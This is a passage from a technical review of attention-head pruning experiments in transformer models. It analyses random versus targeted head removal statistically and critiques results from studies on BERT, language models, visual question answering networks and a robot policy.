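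In the BERT experiments, whole layers were emptied of their heads. It made no consistent difference whether the emptied layers were at the top or the bottom, but emptying the middle layers was worse than emptying the same number of layers at the two ends in 14 of 16 comparisons. Scores could also differ a good deal between sets of layers of equal size. On a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, BERT scored 90.2 per cent without the heads of its six odd-numbered layers and 86.4 per cent without those of its six even-numbered layers.

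Budhraja and colleagues concluded that a head's importance often does not make it hard to prune. This is reasonable for networks that continue training after pruning, but it doesn't show that they could have done without the important heads before that training. Michel and colleagues' translation network, which had no further training, collapsed after it lost more than 60 per cent of its cross-attention heads, whereas Budhraja and colleagues' network, which did, still translated with 5 of its 48. Budhraja and colleagues' tests on the translation network also defined importance by location, so they did not single out the individual heads with recognisable roles.

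### How often a function survives

Random removal without further training gives more direct evidence about how a network works. Suppose that an experimenter removes each head independently with probability $p$. A function that needs all of $m$ heads survives only if every one of them stays. A function that needs any one of them fails only if all of them go:

$$P(\text{all needed}) = (1-p)^m, \qquad P(\text{any one suffices}) = 1 - p^m$$

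With $m = 5$ and $p = 0.5$, the first function survives with probability $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$ and the second with probability $1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$, although both involve the same number of heads. The table compares them with a function that depends on a single head and with a five-step function in which either of two heads can perform each step. The five-step function survives with probability $(1-p^2)^5$.

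| Removal probability | All five heads needed | One head needed | Any one of five suffices | Five steps, two heads for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.90 | >0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | <0.01 | 0.10 | 0.41 | <0.01 |

The function with five duplicated steps usually survives at $p = 0.1$ and usually fails at $p = 0.5$. A network that fails when it loses half of its heads may therefore still have a backup for each step. Testing at several removal rates helps to reveal such backups.

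Researchers usually remove a fixed number of heads instead of deciding for each head separately. This makes little difference in a large network. If they remove exactly 72 of 144 heads, a function that needs five particular heads survives with probability 0.029, compared with 0.031 if each head is removed independently with probability 0.5.

Removing small random sets of heads is unlikely to reveal groups that compensate for one another. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a language model with 128 heads to recall a code word from earlier in the text. The intact model's accuracy was 84.3 per cent. Removing any one of four heads in the first layer left accuracy between 59.6 and 83.1 per cent. Removing all four reduced it to 15.1 per cent, a loss almost twice the sum of the four separate losses. Removing another set of four heads from the same layer made no difference. That layer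 has 16 heads, so a random set of four from that layer has a 1 in 1,820 chance of being the critical group.

### The same average with a different spread

The average score over many draws cannot distinguish a localised function from a distributed one. Let $X_h$ be 1 if head $h$ stays and 0 if it goes, and let each head contribute a share $w_h$ of the performance, with the shares adding up to 1. The score $S$ of a draw is the sum of the shares that remain:

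$$S = \sum_h w_h X_h, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = 1 - p, \qquad \text{Var}(S) = p(1-p)\sum_h w_h^2$$

If each head is removed independently with probability $p$, the network keeps an average of $1 - p$ of its performance, however that performance is divided among the heads. The variance is $p(1-p)$ if one critical head has the whole share, and $p(1-p)/N$ if $N$ heads have equal shares. At $p = 0.5$, both kinds of network keep half of their performance on average. With one critical head, every draw scores either 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is 0.5. With 100 equal heads, the standard deviation is 0.05, and nearly all draws score between 0.4 and 0.6. Researchers therefore need to report the spread and the individual draws as well as the mean.

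Under the same assumptions, dividing $p(1-p)$ by the observed variance gives a rough count of the heads that share the function. A standard deviation of 0.1 at $p = 0.5$ would suggest about 25 heads. Random error from a small test set adds to the variance and makes a function look more localised. Removing a fixed number of heads lowers the variance and makes it look less localised. If all the heads in a network contribute equally and each draw removes exactly half of them, every draw gives the same score.

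A few draws can easily miss a critical head. At $p = 0.1$, three draws all miss it with probability 0.73, and it takes 29 draws for a 95 per cent chance of removing it at least once. Budhraja and colleagues' three draws gave similar scores. At high removal rates, at least one of the three would probably have removed any single critical head, so the close agreement suggests that their retrained networks did not depend on one particular head, though it is weaker evidence about the networks before retraining.

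The shape of the curve does not settle the question either, because a sudden collapse is not evidence of a few critical heads. Suppose 100 heads contribute equally and the network answers correctly as long as at least 50 remain. It then answers correctly in 98 per cent of draws at $p = 0.4$ but only 3 per cent at $p = 0.6$, although no single head matters much.

Accuracy is also an average over questions. If each question depends on a single head, but different questions depend on different heads, overall accuracy falls as $1 - p$ with little spread, just as it does for a distributed function. Only the results for individual questions distinguish the two cases, which is one reason to split results by question type, as a study of visual question answering did.

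### Spread between real draws

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a network with 16 attention heads that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. The researchers kept six random heads, removed the other ten, and repeated this 200 times. They measured performance by AUC, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0.5 for guessing. The average was 0.869, with a standard deviation of 0.125. Some sets scored above 0.93 and others below 0.65, so the average is a poor guide to any single draw. The researchers conclude that the network is somewhat redundant, since many small sets of heads keep most of the information while many others lose it. Six heads that they had identified as the network's main circuit scored 0.953, but 8 of the 200 random sets did at least as well, so the circuit is only one of several sets of six heads that are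 sufficient for good performance.

A single random choice of heads can give a badly misleading result. Xu tested several language models on completing a repeated pair of random words, and removed random heads from the layers that contained the heads of interest. Pythia-1B was right 4.05 per cent of the time when intact and 36.05 per cent of the time after the first random draw of heads was removed. Eight more draws gave scores between 0.65 and 28.3 per cent, with an average of 8 per cent. In OLMo-1B, all eight draws gave scores within one percentage point of the intact score. Xu looked for the cause of the jump in Pythia-1B but could not find it.

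Xu recommends at least five draws when random removal has a large or unexpected effect, but considers one draw adequate when the effect is small. Relying on one draw is risky because the layers may contain a critical head that the researcher has not identified. A draw that removes only a few heads will usually leave that head in place, so the score will stay close to that of the intact model.

Even the standard deviation can be unreliable. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes removing random sets of neurons, which are smaller units than heads. A few sets included neurons that the model depended on heavily, and the spread kept growing as the researchers added more draws. They therefore compared their chosen neurons with the average random set and did not express the difference in standard deviations. A plot of all the draws would show such rare failures.

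The individual draws can also help to locate the critical heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* used them to find the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers removed 2 per cent of the model's 1,024 heads at a time, in 100 different random combinations, and recorded the score $y_i$ of each draw. They then fitted a regression:

$$y_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_h \Phi_{ih}\, x_h$$

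Here $\Phi_{ih}$ is 1 if draw $i$ removed head $h$ and 0 otherwise, $\beta_0$ is the estimated score with all heads in place, and $x_h$ is the estimated effect of removing head $h$. A penalty on the size of the effects pushes most of them to zero. In one comparison, removing the five heads with the most negative effects lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 48 points. A search that tested heads one at a time, repeating the tests after each choice, found five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by 55 points, but it needed 5,120 evaluations, compared with 100 for the random draws.

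The method relies on the effects of removing different heads being additive, so it is likely to miss heads that can compensate for each other. At a removal rate of 2 per cent, a given pair of heads is removed together in about one draw out of 2,500, so a set of 100 draws would almost never include the loss of both.

### Random removal as a baseline

Researchers now often remove heads at random to check whether the heads they have chosen matter more than others. How redundant a model appears depends strongly on the test. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) reports that removing growing numbers of random heads hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B's performance on questions about different kinds of reasoning. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) removed 50 random heads from the same model, about 5 per cent of the total. The model's average accuracy on mathematics problems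 in four languages fell from 60.7 to 42 per cent, while its score on questions about a given text fell only from 31.7 to 30.2. The loss in mathematics also varied by language, from 6 points in English to 34 in Swahili.

Random sets are also not a neutral baseline, because they sometimes include critical heads. This may be why the heads that attend to the unique item in a pattern again looked harmless by comparison when Pinier and colleagues averaged over all 17 models. At 30 per cent of heads removed, removing these heads lowered performance by 14 percentage points less than removing random ones.

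*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* used random removal as a baseline in a study of memorised text. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first $k$ tokens (words or parts of words), reproduced the next $k$ exactly. In three models, they used learned gates to find heads that were not needed to predict WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then compared removing these heads with removing the same number at random, averaging the random results over five draws. The table shows perplexity on WikiText, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and the number of passages reproduced with $k = 32$. Each cell gives results for the intact model, gate-guided removal and random removal, in that order.

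| Model | Heads kept | Perplexity | Passages reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 471 of 1,200 | 10.08 / 9.16 / 146.82 | 5,540 / 473 / 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 628 of 1,024 | 7.56 / 7.32 / 18.30 | 20,000 / 2,875 / 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 650 of 1,024 | 6.90 / 6.73 / 17.20 | 20,000 / 3,500 / 4,751 |

Both kinds of removal greatly reduced memorisation, but random removal also ruined the models' ability to predict ordinary text. A model that can no longer write coherently will not reproduce its training data either, so the number of passages it reproduces is not very informative on its own.

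GPT-2-XL could predict WikiText without the 61 per cent of its heads that the gates closed, but removing the same share at random damaged its predictions. Random removal can do this damage even if few heads are important, because a function that needs two particular heads keeps both in only 15 per cent of draws. The heads that the gates closed were redundant only for predicting WikiText, since the model reproduced far fewer memorised passages without them.

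The researchers conclude that memorisation is distributed across many heads, because gates trained on a different task, predicting the last word of a passage, closed a different set of heads and also reduced memorisation. But in GPT-2-XL the two sets contain 729 and 558 of the model's 1,200 heads, so they must share at least 87, and would share about 339 if they were independent. A few critical heads that belong to both sets could therefore explain the reduction in both cases.

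The paper gives only averages over its five random draws, although the individual results could have been better evidence. With random removal, Pythia-2.8B reproduced 4,326 of 20,000 passages on average. If the loss were spread over many heads, each draw would probably give a figure close to that. But if memorisation depended on a few particular heads, one draw might leave it intact and four might destroy it, which would give a similar average of 4,000. The averages for GPT-2-XL also probably contain a mistake, because for each of the three values of $k$ the paper reports exactly the same number of memorised passages after random removal whether the model kept 471 heads or 642.

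### When removing a head raises the score

Removing heads sometimes improves performance. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed heads one at a time from four layers in each of four language models and tested the models on 500 mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing one head from layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability problems from 63 to 79 per cent. They suggest that some heads contribute redundant or even harmful information.

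The gain could be due to chance. Scores in this category change in steps of about 2.6 points, which implies 38 problems, so the model solved 30 of them instead of 24. This was also the best result from 48 heads. Suppose that removing any head changed the outcome on eight problems, and that each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss. About 3.5 per cent of heads, or one or two of the 48, would then produce a net gain of at least six problems by chance. The paper's summary plot has the same flaw, because it shows the best head for each subject and layer, and the best of many noisy scores usually beats the intact model.

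A fairer comparison is with a random head from the same layer. Removing one of the 12 heads in layer 15 gave an average accuracy of about 66 per cent on these problems, only 3 points above the intact model. The paper's second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained a system on separate problems to choose which head to remove for each new question, then generated several answers per question, each with a different head removed. At least one answer was correct more often when the system chose the heads than when they were chosen at random. This suggests that the best head to remove depends on the question. If so, these heads affect the answers, so they are not simply spare copies of one another.

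Removing larger sets of heads at random can also produce gains similar to those from removing chosen heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) removed heads from a vision-language model to stop words written in a picture from misleading it. On the easy and medium versions of the test, removing the same number of random heads from the same layers gave a score within five answers, out of 3,166, of the score from removing the chosen heads. Removing the chosen heads did better only on the hard version, by 28 answers. The comparison used a single random draw for each version.

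The mathematics experiments also found heads that were essential to the models' performance. Removing head 3 from the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B lowered its accuracy on algebra from 94 to 2 per cent. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* independently identified the same head as important for both mathematics and programming. Removing a random 10 per cent of this model's heads would leave that one in place nine times out of ten.

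## Visual question answering: which questions survive random removal

Because an average score can hide large differences between kinds of question, Kervadec and colleagues compared them in two small transformers that answer questions about photographs. One, called the oracle, receives the true name and attributes of every object in the picture, taken from human annotations. The other, called the noisy model, receives the output of an object detector, which misses some objects and mislabels others. The oracle could still answer some kinds of question after random interventions on most of its heads, but it failed early on others. In the noisy model, the kind of question made no clear difference.

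### The task and the two networks

The questions come from GQA (Hudson and Manning, 2019), a collection of 22 million questions about 113,000 images. Hudson and Manning generated the questions automatically from descriptions of the objects in each image, so every question comes with the steps that lead to its answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the steps are to select the tables, filter for the white one, find the apple on it and query its colour.

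Kervadec and colleagues grouped the questions by 54 such functions, four of which matter for the random removal experiment. "Filter" narrows a set of objects to those with some property, usually as an intermediate step. "Choose" picks one of two named options, as in "Is the apple green or red?" "Verify" checks a single statement ("Is the apple red?"), and "and" combines two checks ("Is the apple red and shiny?").

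*VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in more detail. Each network has 136 heads. Nine layers process only the words of the question, and five process only the objects. Five cross-modal layers then combine the two, using four kinds of attention. In vision-to-language attention, each word collects information from the objects. In language-to-vision attention, each object collects information from the words. The other two kinds connect words with words and objects with objects. Across all the layers, 56 heads connect words with words, 40 connect objects with objects, and 20 work in each direction between words and objects. The network predicts its answer from a marker placed before the first word of the question, so the answer always comes from the language side.

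The oracle answers 91.5 per cent of GQA's validation questions correctly, while a network of the same design trained on detected objects answers 61.7 per cent. The gap is widest for questions with rare answers, where Jaunet and colleagues report accuracies of about 80 per cent for the oracle and 20 per cent for the standard network.

### How evenly a head spreads its attention

Before intervening on any heads, Kervadec and colleagues measured how concentrated their attention was. They counted the tokens (here, words or objects) that hold 90 per cent of a head's attention. With the weights sorted from largest to smallest as $\alpha_{(1)} \ge \alpha_{(2)} \ge \dots$, this number is

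$$k = \min\Bigl\{m : \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_{(i)} \ge 0.9\Bigr\}$$

In the mug example, the two largest weights were 0.67 and 0.24, which add up to 0.91, so $k$ is 2. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 36 objects has a $k$ of 33.

Most of the oracle's heads that update the objects, both within vision and from language to vision, spread their attention almost evenly. The heads that update the words are more selective, and their $k$ depends on the question. Some heads attend to a single token for some questions and to all tokens equally for others. When a question requires choosing a colour, three of the four vision-to-language heads in the third cross-modal layer focus their attention and the fourth spreads it out. Kervadec and colleagues point out that $k$ describes only the shape of the attention, so a head with the same low $k$ on two questions may be attending to quite different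 objects.

### Flattening one kind of attention at a time

Kervadec and colleagues "prune" a head by flattening its attention to uniform weights, so the head still passes on an average over its inputs. They flattened all the oracle's heads of one kind at a time.

| Heads flattened | Accuracy on GQA validation (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5 |
| Within language | 37.9 |
| Within vision | 91.4 |
| Vision to language | 52.8 |
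| Language to vision | 68.1 |

The paper's text contradicts the last row of its table. According to the text, flattening the language-to-vision heads hardly affects the oracle, but the table shows a loss of 23.4 percentage points. Swapping the two cross-modal figures would not resolve the conflict, because the loss would then be 38.7 points. The published conference version has the same wording and numbers. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, the oracle needs selective attention in both directions between language and vision, and can do without it only within vision.

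The loss is also surprising because most language-to-vision heads already attend almost evenly. The median values of $k$ may hide a few selective heads, or a few questions on which the heads become selective.

Kervadec and colleagues conclude that most of the reasoning takes place among the words, after these have taken in information from the image. The network's design makes a result like this likely, because the answer comes from the language side and damage there affects it directly. Flattening the within-language heads also affects 56 heads, while flattening either cross-modal direction affects only 20. With the within-language heads flattened, the oracle scores slightly below the 41.1 per cent that Hudson and Manning report, on a different part of GQA, for a network that gets no image. Much of the damage may therefore come from the network losing its ability to process the question.

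### Random flattening by kind of question

Kervadec and colleagues next flattened randomly chosen heads in the cross-modal layers, from none to all 80, and plotted the accuracy for each function. Half of the heads in these layers work within language or within vision.

In the oracle, accuracy on "filter" and "choose" questions fell only after a large share of the heads had been flattened. Accuracy on "verify" and "and" questions fell steeply early on before the curve bent sharply. Kervadec and colleagues take this as evidence that the oracle is modular, meaning that it has learned to handle functions differently and spreads some over more heads than others. In the noisy model, the curves seemed unrelated to the function.

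The curves alone cannot establish modularity, because questions that need more evidence can fail earlier even if every head contributes to every type of question. Suppose that all 80 heads contribute equally, and that a "verify" question needs at least 60 working heads while a "choose" question needs at least 20. Accuracy on "verify" would then collapse once more than 25 per cent of the heads were flat, and accuracy on "choose" once more than 75 per cent were, which is similar to the pattern in the oracle.

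The main text also does not state how many random draws went into each point or how much they varied.

### Chance level, difficulty and answer options

Hudson and Manning's results for simpler methods help test other explanations. The table gives the percentage accuracy of always choosing the most common answer to that kind of question, of a network that sees only the question, of MAC (a network designed for multi-step questions), and of people. "And" questions belong to the logical type.

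| Type of question | Most common answer | Question only | MAC, with image | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | 58.8 | 65.8 | 75.5 | 90.1 |
| Logical | 50.1 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 88.5 |
| Choose | 26.6 | 57.2 | 70.6 | 94.3 |
| Open | 17.0 | 22.7 | 38.9 | 87.4 |

A network can answer a yes/no question correctly by luck, so its accuracy on such questions stays fairly high even when it is guessing. In *Chop Chop BERT*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2021) skipped a random half of the 12 layers in VisualBERT, another network that answers questions about images. Accuracy on whether an object is present fell from 95.2 to 52 per cent, while accuracy on what people are doing fell from 46.5 per cent to zero. The 52 per cent is about what guessing between yes and no would give, so it does not show that any of the network's ability to answer these questions survived.

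In the oracle, such floors make the difference between question types look smaller than it is. Suppose two types start at 95 per cent and fall to 80. With a floor of 60 per cent, the network has kept 57 per cent of its advantage over guessing, but with a floor of 20 per cent it has kept 80 per cent. Correcting for chance would make "verify" and "and" questions look even more fragile compared with open questions, many of which involve filtering. The sharp bend in their curves has a simpler explanation, because a curve that falls quickly towards a floor of 50 or 60 per cent has to level off there, however the heads are arranged.

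Difficulty could account for some of the early failures. An "and" question usually requires two checks. If flattening leaves each check correct 90 per cent of the time, independently, both are correct 81 per cent of the time. If each is correct 70 per cent of the time, both are correct only 49 per cent of the time. "And" questions could therefore fail early even if each check were as widely distributed as filtering. Having to pass two checks does not explain why single checks fail early too. In the table, MAC makes 28 per cent fewer errors than the question-only network on "verify" questions, 31 per cent fewer on "choose" questions and 22 per cent fewer on logical ones. By this rough measure, logical questions are the hardest of the three, but "verify" questions are only slightly harder than "choose" questions. A better test would compare questions that the intact oracle answers with equal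 confidence.

The number of possible answers does not separate the groups either, since "verify" and "choose" questions both have two but respond in opposite ways. It may matter more that a "choose" question names both options. In the picture of the red mug, the green bowl and the blue book, a flattened head's even blend of colours is enough to answer "Is the mug red or yellow?", because nothing in the picture is yellow. The blend does not help with "Is the mug red?" or "Is the mug green?", because both colours are present and the answer depends on which one belongs to the mug.

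This could resolve a puzzle in the paper. Questions with "choose" functions survive flattening longest, although one would expect it to harm them most, since most of these functions make the oracle's heads attend very selectively and Kervadec and colleagues describe attention as fundamental for them. Either several heads make the same selection and can replace one another, or the average is often good enough to choose between two named options. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from a different picture would help to decide between these explanations, because the average would then no longer describe the right scene.

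A question can also involve more than one function. "Is the apple on the white table red?" involves both filtering and verifying, so the "filter" curve can include questions that end in a yes/no check. The curve therefore doesn't measure filtering alone.

The noisy model's similar curves for different question types are weak evidence that it lacks modules. It is only about 20 points more accurate than a network that sees only the question, while the oracle is about 50 points more accurate. The noisy model therefore has little accuracy to lose when heads are removed, so differences between question types would be hard to see even if they existed. Detection errors add to the problem because the heads can't recover an object that the detector missed.

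### Do different questions depend on different heads?

Showing that two functions use separate heads requires finding one set of heads whose removal harms the first function more, and another set whose removal harms the second more. Gao and colleagues found only the first of these effects, and they skipped whole layers rather than individual heads. Skipping any one of VisualBERT's last seven layers changed accuracy on object presence by less than 0.1 per cent of its original value, but skipping the sixth, seventh or ninth layer lowered accuracy on activities by 14 to 16 per cent. The later layers therefore do something that is necessary for answering questions about activities but not about presence. No layer clearly had the opposite effect, because the early layers matter for both.

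Gao and colleagues also zeroed single heads, which had little effect on most question types. The largest loss was 11.5 per cent of the original accuracy, on questions about what objects are used for. The reported percentages imply that VisualBERT originally answered 52 of 171 such questions correctly, so the loss was six answers.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, tested six newer models on questions split into steps. Each step was labelled with one of eight functions, such as recognising objects or doing arithmetic. They trained classifiers to predict a step's function from a single head's output, and selected the 10 per cent of heads whose outputs predicted it best. They removed a head by multiplying its output by a small factor such as 0.001, which takes away the average as well as the selection.

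In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, removing up to 10 per cent of heads at random had little effect, but performance fell sharply when more than 25 per cent were removed. This pattern fits better with functions that tolerate the loss of some of their heads and fail once too many are gone. It fits less well with Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that larger random sets begin to include critical heads, because a random set of any size includes, on average, a proportional share of them.

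Removing the selected heads did far more damage than removing random ones. A language model used as a judge rated 65.9 per cent of the arithmetic steps correct after random removal and none after removal of the heads selected for arithmetic. The corresponding scores were 85.3 and 1.3 per cent for inference, and 63.4 and 1.6 per cent for decisions. Scores this low on several functions suggest that the model may have stopped giving usable answers.

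The most direct test of modularity is to remove the heads selected for one function and measure performance on another. Jiang and colleagues found that performance on a function dropped significantly more when they removed the heads selected for that function, which supports some specialisation. They also found heads that contribute to several functions, so the functions are not fully separate.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention in Space*, used a similar design for questions about where things are. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on spatial perception was 80 per cent after random heads were removed and 57.7 per cent after the same number of selected heads were removed. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the figures were 75 and 44.7 per cent. These losses are large, but both models still answered many spatial questions correctly, so either those questions do not depend on the selected heads or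 other heads can replace them.

### Switching heads off on single questions

Jaunet and colleagues built VisQA, a tool that displays all 136 heads, coloured by $k$, next to the image and the network's most likely answers to a single question. The user can inspect which words and objects a head connects, flatten any selection of heads, and ask again.

Six deep learning experts who had not worked on the tool tried it on six questions. They studied a third network, which starts from the oracle's learned weights and then trains on detected objects. The network's answers were hidden. In 75 per cent of cases the experts correctly predicted whether the network would be right, and in 61 per cent they predicted its exact answer. They also judged, with 75 per cent precision, whether it was reasoning or relying on a bias in its training data. If every expert judged every question, each figure is based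 on only 36 judgements about the same six questions.

The sessions led to several causal tests, including one on the question "Is the person wearing shorts?" The experts noticed that heads in the first language-to-vision layer linked the word "shorts" to the right object. When Jaunet and colleagues flattened the four heads of that layer, the answer changed from a correct "yes" to "no", the more frequent answer, and attention in the following vision-to-language layers became more even. This is further evidence, from a different network than the oracle, that selective attention from language to vision matters.

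Another question was "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?", about a picture without knives. The network wrongly answered "yes", but answered correctly when the two nouns were swapped. Many heads attended strongly to "both" and hardly any to "and". Flattening 19 heads that focused on "both" made the network answer correctly in either word order. On the 34 questions in the evaluation set that contain "and", flattening these heads raised accuracy from 62 to 76 per cent, and from 64 to 74 per cent when the words on either side of "and" were swapped.

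These gains amount to about five and three questions respectively. Jaunet and colleagues did not compare them with the effect of flattening 19 other heads. Flattening may also make the network answer "no" more often, as it did for the shorts. This would raise the score if "no" were the right answer to most of the questions the network had got wrong. The result does not contradict the early failure of "and" questions in the oracle, because the 19 heads were chosen for a suspected fault and most lie outside the cross-modal layers.

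In a third case, the detector had missed a hair dryer, and the network answered that a woman was holding a remote control. Some heads linked the words "holding" and "woman" to objects labelled as a television and a knob. Flattening those heads changed the answer to "cell phone", which is also wrong but more common in the training data. This shows that the heads influenced the answer, but it does not establish that the television or the knob led the network to answer "remote control". Jaunet and colleagues caution that single cases cannot confirm or refute a hypothesis, but can suggest what to test on larger sets of questions.

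## Keeping only the heads that attend to the relevant object

The experts who tried VisQA chose heads by looking at what they attended to. Selective retention does this systematically by keeping only the heads that attend most to the object a question is about. Researchers have seldom run this experiment in full. Most studies of heads that attend to objects remove the chosen heads and keep the rest, or examine the heads' attention maps without removing anything.

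### The procedure

The first step is to mark the tokens that belong to the relevant object. Vision-language models usually divide an image into a grid of patches and treat each patch as a token, so the relevant tokens are the patches that overlap the object.

Next, the experimenter scores each head by its average attention to those tokens. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*, define the score as

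$$s_h = \mathbb{E}_{x \in q}\Bigl[\sum_{y \in \Omega} \alpha^{(h)}_{x \to y}\Bigr]$$

Here $q$ is the set of question tokens, $\Omega$ is the set of tokens that cover the object, and $\alpha^{(h)}_{x \to y}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $y$ when it processes token $x$. In the red mug example, the head gave the mug a weight of 0.67 when it processed the word "mug", so it would score 0.67 on that word.

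A head can score high without singling out the object. Suppose the object covers a third of the picture. Head A gives 90 per cent of its attention to the picture and spreads it evenly, so it scores 0.30. Head B gives only 25 per cent to the picture, but all of it to the object, so it scores 0.25. A ranks above B although its attention does not depend on where the object is. One remedy is to divide the object's share of a head's attention to the picture by the object's share of the picture's area, which gives 1 for A and 3 for B. *Look at Where You Think* dealt with the same problem by comparing the evidence box with control boxes of equal size.

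The experimenter then keeps the $k$ heads with the highest scores and removes the rest. The images used to choose the heads should differ from the test images. A vision-language model needs many heads to process the question and write a grammatical answer, and these may never attend to the object. Removing them would make the model fail even if the chosen heads handled all the visual processing. A fairer test removes only heads that carry information from the picture to the words, or replaces the unchosen heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros.

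Three comparison sets of $k$ heads help interpret the result. Keeping $k$ random heads tests whether the choice of heads matters at all. Keeping $k$ random heads from the same layers as the selected heads tests whether attention to the object matters, or only depth in the network. Keeping the $k$ heads with the largest measured effect on the task tests how well selecting heads by attention works compared with selecting them by effect. Both random comparisons need many draws.

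### Why keeping and removing test different things

Let $N$ be the set of all heads, $K$ the chosen ones, and $f(S)$ the network's performance with only the heads in $S$. Removing the chosen heads measures $f(N \setminus K)$, which tests whether they are necessary as a group. Keeping only the chosen heads measures $f(K)$, which tests whether they are sufficient. These are measurements of different networks, so we cannot work out one result from the other.

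| Only the chosen heads kept | Only the chosen heads removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance survives | Performance collapses | The function is localised in the chosen heads |
| Performance survives | Performance survives | The chosen heads suffice, but other heads can replace them |
| Performance collapses | Performance collapses | The chosen heads are needed, but depend on other heads |
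| Performance collapses | Performance survives | The chosen heads contribute little, or have backups and also depend on other heads |

These explanations also depend on how the comparison sets perform. If random heads from the same layers preserve performance as well as the object-attending heads do, attention to the object is not the reason for the success. If the heads with the largest measured effect preserve performance but the object-attending heads do not, the function is localised, but attention to the object is the wrong criterion for finding the heads responsible. If every small set fails, the function may be distributed, or $k$ may be too small.

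Selecting heads by attention can keep the wrong ones because the score depends only on the weights $\alpha_j$, which are just one factor in what a head adds to the network. A head can give the mug a weight of 0.67 and still contribute almost nothing if the mug's value vector $v_j$ is very small, if the output matrix $W^O_h$ shrinks the result, or if later layers don't use it. Selecting by attention to the mug can also remove a head that carries information about it. For example, an early layer may copy the mug's colour to the last word of the question, and a later head may then carry the colour by attending to that word instead of the mug.

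### Reading attention maps

Some claims about object-attending heads come from studies that only read attention maps. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used ten models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters to locate objects from descriptions such as "third from right". They first excluded from consideration the heads that gave little attention to the picture. For each of 1,000 images with descriptions, they listed the ten remaining heads whose attention formed the most compact clusters, then selected the three heads listed most often. This procedure does not use the object's true position, but the attention of heads listed more often also overlapped better with the described object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

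To locate an object, Kang and colleagues added up the three heads' attention maps and drew a box around the region with the most attention. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the box was correct for 87.2 per cent of descriptions in one test set, compared with 87.8 per cent for Shikra-13B, a model of similar size trained specifically to draw boxes. In the related task of tracing the object's outline, the average score over the ten models rose from 64.5 with one head to 67.1 with three, then fell to 58.9 with five. Choosing new heads for every image lowered box accuracy from 87.2 to 67.4 per cent, presumably because a compact cluster of attention in a single image can easily fall on the wrong object.

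The paper describes the three heads as "sufficient" for competitive localisation. They are sufficient for an outside program that draws boxes, but the result does not show that they would be sufficient if the other heads were removed. All of the model's heads were running, and the attention map of a head in layer 14 depends on everything the earlier layers computed. The result also does not show whether the model uses these heads to answer questions.

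*Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) similarly uses a few heads to decide which image tokens a model can discard to save time. It compares decisions based on two to ten visually oriented heads with decisions based on all heads. The choice of heads matters when the model discards tokens in its early layers, but makes almost no difference when it discards them later. Here too, the experiment removes tokens and leaves every head running.

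The clearest robot example also relies on reading a head's attention. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. To prevent collisions, a safety program must identify the object the arm is meant to touch and treat all the others as obstacles. Over four episodes, they measured how much attention each head gave to the object the arm was reaching for, or to the destination while the arm was placing something. The third head of layer 12 scored highest, and they used it in all their main experiments. Their program adds up this head's attention to each object over recent frames and divides it by the object's visible area. It then takes the object with the highest result as the target if its lead is large enough. Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds.

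With stationary obstacles and a safety program that reads the head, the arm completed its task without a collision in 57 per cent of episodes, averaged over eight test conditions. It did so in 59 per cent with a program that received the obstacle's true position from the simulator, and in 16 per cent without any safety program. The head therefore identifies the target well enough to be useful. With moving obstacles, the arm succeeded in 56 per cent of episodes with the program that reads the head and 26 per cent with the one given the true starting position. However, the second program never updated the obstacle's position, so much of this gain may come from tracking the objects. Park and colleagues did not remove the head, so the experiments do not show that π0.5 needs it to choose its movements. Removing the head and checking whether the arm still reaches for the right object would test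 this directly.

In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) found object information in many more heads. They studied DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. For each head, they mapped how similar the patches' queries were to one another, did the same for keys and values, and averaged the three maps. Using 4,000 photographs, they grouped heads with similar maps and selected the group with the most heads from the last layer, where earlier work had found the clearest outlines of objects. This group also included many heads from layers 8 to 10 and some from earlier layers, but 4 of the 12 heads in the last layer seldom belonged to it. Using the group's maps improved an existing method for finding objects by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points.

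Rawlekar and colleagues conclude that object information is distributed across the network, by which they mean that an observer can read it from many places. The heads might hold redundant copies of the same outline, or each might hold a different part. DINO's later layers might also use only some of these heads. Only removing heads could distinguish these cases, and the study did not remove any.

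### Removing heads that attend to the picture

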